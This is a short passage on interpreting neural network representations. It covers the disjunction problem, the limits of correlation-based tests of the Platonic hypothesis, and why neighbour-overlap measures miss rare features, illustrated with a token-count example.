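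The disjunction problem is a further, philosophical difficulty. If a representation is active for horses, and for cows at dusk, it could stand for horses and sometimes be wrong, or it could stand for "horse or cow at dusk". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlation-based methods, such as those used to test the Platonic hypothesis, can't settle such questions.

Like explained variance, neighbour overlap barely reflects rare features. A thousand captions of 20 tokens each contain only 20,000 tokens, so a feature active on one token in 100,000 would probably not appear in them.
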